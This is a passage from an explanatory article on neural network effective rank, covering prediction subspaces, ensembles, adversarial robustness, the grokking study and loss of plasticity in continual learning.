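The predictions followed image A, and agreement with image B was close to chance. The agreement figure for Waterbirds is higher because about three quarters of its training images show landbirds, so two random images often share a label. Image B still had some effect on the networks' outputs. Replacing everything outside the subspace changed the output scores by 25 to 39% of their size, but rarely changed the predicted class.

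In the "lazy" regime, where initial weights are larger and barely change during training, the effective rank of the first layer stayed high. Morwani and colleagues searched directly for directions that gave correct answers on their own, and still found small subspaces that largely determined the predictions. On Waterbirds, six dimensions were enough for 89.7% agreement with image A, compared with 90.5% accuracy on unmixed features. A high effective rank of the weights therefore does not guarantee that a network uses many directions of its input.

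### Training a second network on the remaining directions

If the ignored directions contain useful information, another network should be able to learn from them. Morwani and colleagues removed the first network's subspace from the features and trained a second network on what remained. They also measured how much the networks' mistakes differed. The last two columns of the table show, for each pair, the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network avoids.

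| Dataset | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network | Mistakes avoided, independently trained pair | Mistakes avoided, first and second networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | 93.4% | 91.4% | 3.9% | 21.2% |
| Imagenette | 79.7% | 71.9% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 89.9% | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 5.6% |

The second network lost less than half a point on Waterbirds and almost eight points on Imagenette, so the amount of redundant information varies by dataset. When Morwani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features, averaging the outputs of the first and second networks gave clearly higher accuracy than averaging two independently trained networks. This intervention has a suitable control because both ensembles contain two networks. The result supports using more directions, but the first and second networks still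 shared most of their mistakes.

Yunis extended the idea to every layer of a four-layer network trained on MNIST-CIFAR. After each round of training, Yunis trained a new network from scratch and prevented it from using the strongest singular directions of its predecessors. In early rounds, exchanging the digits reversed nearly every prediction, while exchanging the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, exchanging the photographs produced error rates above 70%, though accuracy on normal images also fell because the photographs were harder to learn. Training with Muon, an optimiser that tends to raise the effective rank of weights, did not make the network use the photographs.

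The method barely helped at a larger scale. Yunis trained ensembles on small ImageNet images and fitted linear classifiers to their features on CIFAR-100. Blocking the earlier directions gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks trained independently. Networks trained with blocking had features about as similar to each other as those of independent networks, probably because a network can encode the same information along different directions. Replacing blocking with a penalty on similarity between the networks' Gram matrices raised accuracy to 35.7%, but did not improve language models.

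### Changed inputs and changed weights

Some studies associate robustness with low rank and others with high rank. They differ in what they change after training.

Adversarial training protects a network against small changes to its inputs by training it on inputs altered to cause mistakes. In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) found that this training lowered the rank of some weight matrices in two small image networks. Their "effective rank" is the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, which is 8/4.69 = 1.71 for the running example. For k equal singular values, it gives √k instead of k.

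A linear classifier shows how low rank could improve robustness to attack. Suppose all the data lie along the first coordinate and the classifier computes x₁ + x₂. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can change the output by up to 2ε. Removing x₂ halves that maximum without changing any prediction on the original data. Here the removed direction contains no data, but the networks Shah and colleagues studied ignored directions that predicted the label.

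Langenberg and colleagues also tried to make networks robust by penalising rank. With a penalty that encouraged sparse weights already in place, a stronger nuclear-norm penalty on one layer made a clothing classifier harder to fool. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.2% to 84.0%, and adversarial training gave both more robustness and a higher accuracy of 86.4%. A nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks the weights, so lower rank may not have caused the improvement in robustness.

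*Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that language models compressed by low-rank factorisation lose less accuracy under attack. Factorisation changes rank more directly, but a model that loses less accuracy may not be more accurate under attack. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that low-rank training must also control the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest one kept. Keeping only the singular values 4 and 2 of the running example lowers this ratio from 4 to 2, and making them equal lowers it to 1. By this argument, the most robust layer of a given rank has a flat spectrum, and therefore the highest effective rank possible for that rank.

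*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examines how further training affects two transformers that had learned addition modulo 67. Both had 100% test accuracy and the same total weight norm. One was trained with the optimiser AdamW, and the other came from a sampling method that favours solutions occupying a large volume of weight space. Zhang and colleagues then trained both on 500 new examples with random labels, mixed with the original training data. After the networks had memorised the new examples, the AdamW network's test accuracy on the original task had fallen to about 75%, and the sampled network's to about 95%.

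Before the additional training, the sampled network's attention and feedforward matrices had a much higher effective rank than the AdamW network's. Its query matrix, for example, had an effective rank of 96.8, compared with 2.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that richer features protected the original knowledge, but describe the evidence as correlational. They used only one starting network of each kind and varied only the later training across their ten random seeds.

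The high rank may also come mostly from random weights. A random 128 × 128 matrix has an effective rank of about 103, close to that of the sampled query matrix. Sampling by volume leaves weights random wherever the task does not constrain them, so the unconstrained directions need not contain any features. They could still help if the network can store new examples in them without disturbing the old solution.

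These results are compatible. In a single linear layer, changing the input by δ changes the output by Wδ, which depends on the spectrum of W. Changing the weights by ΔW changes the output by ΔWx, which does not depend on W. So a spectrum that makes a network robust to changes in its inputs may not make it robust to changes in its weights.

### Loss of plasticity

Low rank may also make it harder for a network to learn later tasks. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, as distinct from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two ImageNet classes. With standard training, accuracy was up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was close to or below that of a linear network.

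Dohare and colleagues ran related experiments on CIFAR-100 and a simulated walking robot. As plasticity declined, many units became inactive and the features became less diverse, as measured by what the paper calls stable rank. The researchers preserved plasticity and kept the features diverse by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random weights. Resetting changes the units' activity and weights as well as the rank, so we cannot tell from this intervention which change preserved plasticity.

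*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found the same association in four architectures trained on 40 successive image tasks. Effective rank fell as units became inactive or duplicated one another. Part of this link is arithmetic, because a unit that always outputs zero or exactly copies another adds a column to the feature matrix without raising its rank. If 60 of 100 units are inactive, the rank cannot exceed 40. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), the best-performing methods generally kept a higher effective rank, but they also had fewer inactive units.

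One possible mechanism involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, report that most of these eigenvalues collapse towards zero before a network fails to learn new tasks. In a linearised network, each gradient step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the direction's eigenvalue. After 1,000 steps, less than 0.01% of the error remains if ηλ is 0.01, but 99% remains if ηλ is 0.00001. The network therefore has practically no chance of learning a new task in the available time if most of the task's error lies in such flat directions.

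Prakash and colleagues therefore combined an L2 penalty, a form of weight decay, with a penalty that keeps the effective rank of the features high. The combination preserved plasticity at least as well as existing methods. This is stronger evidence than a falling curve, but an L2 penalty alone kept Dohare and colleagues' networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Weight decay usually lowers the rank of weights, so low weight rank alone is unlikely to explain the loss of plasticity. To measure the contribution of feature rank, researchers need to vary the rank penalty while holding the L2 penalty fixed.
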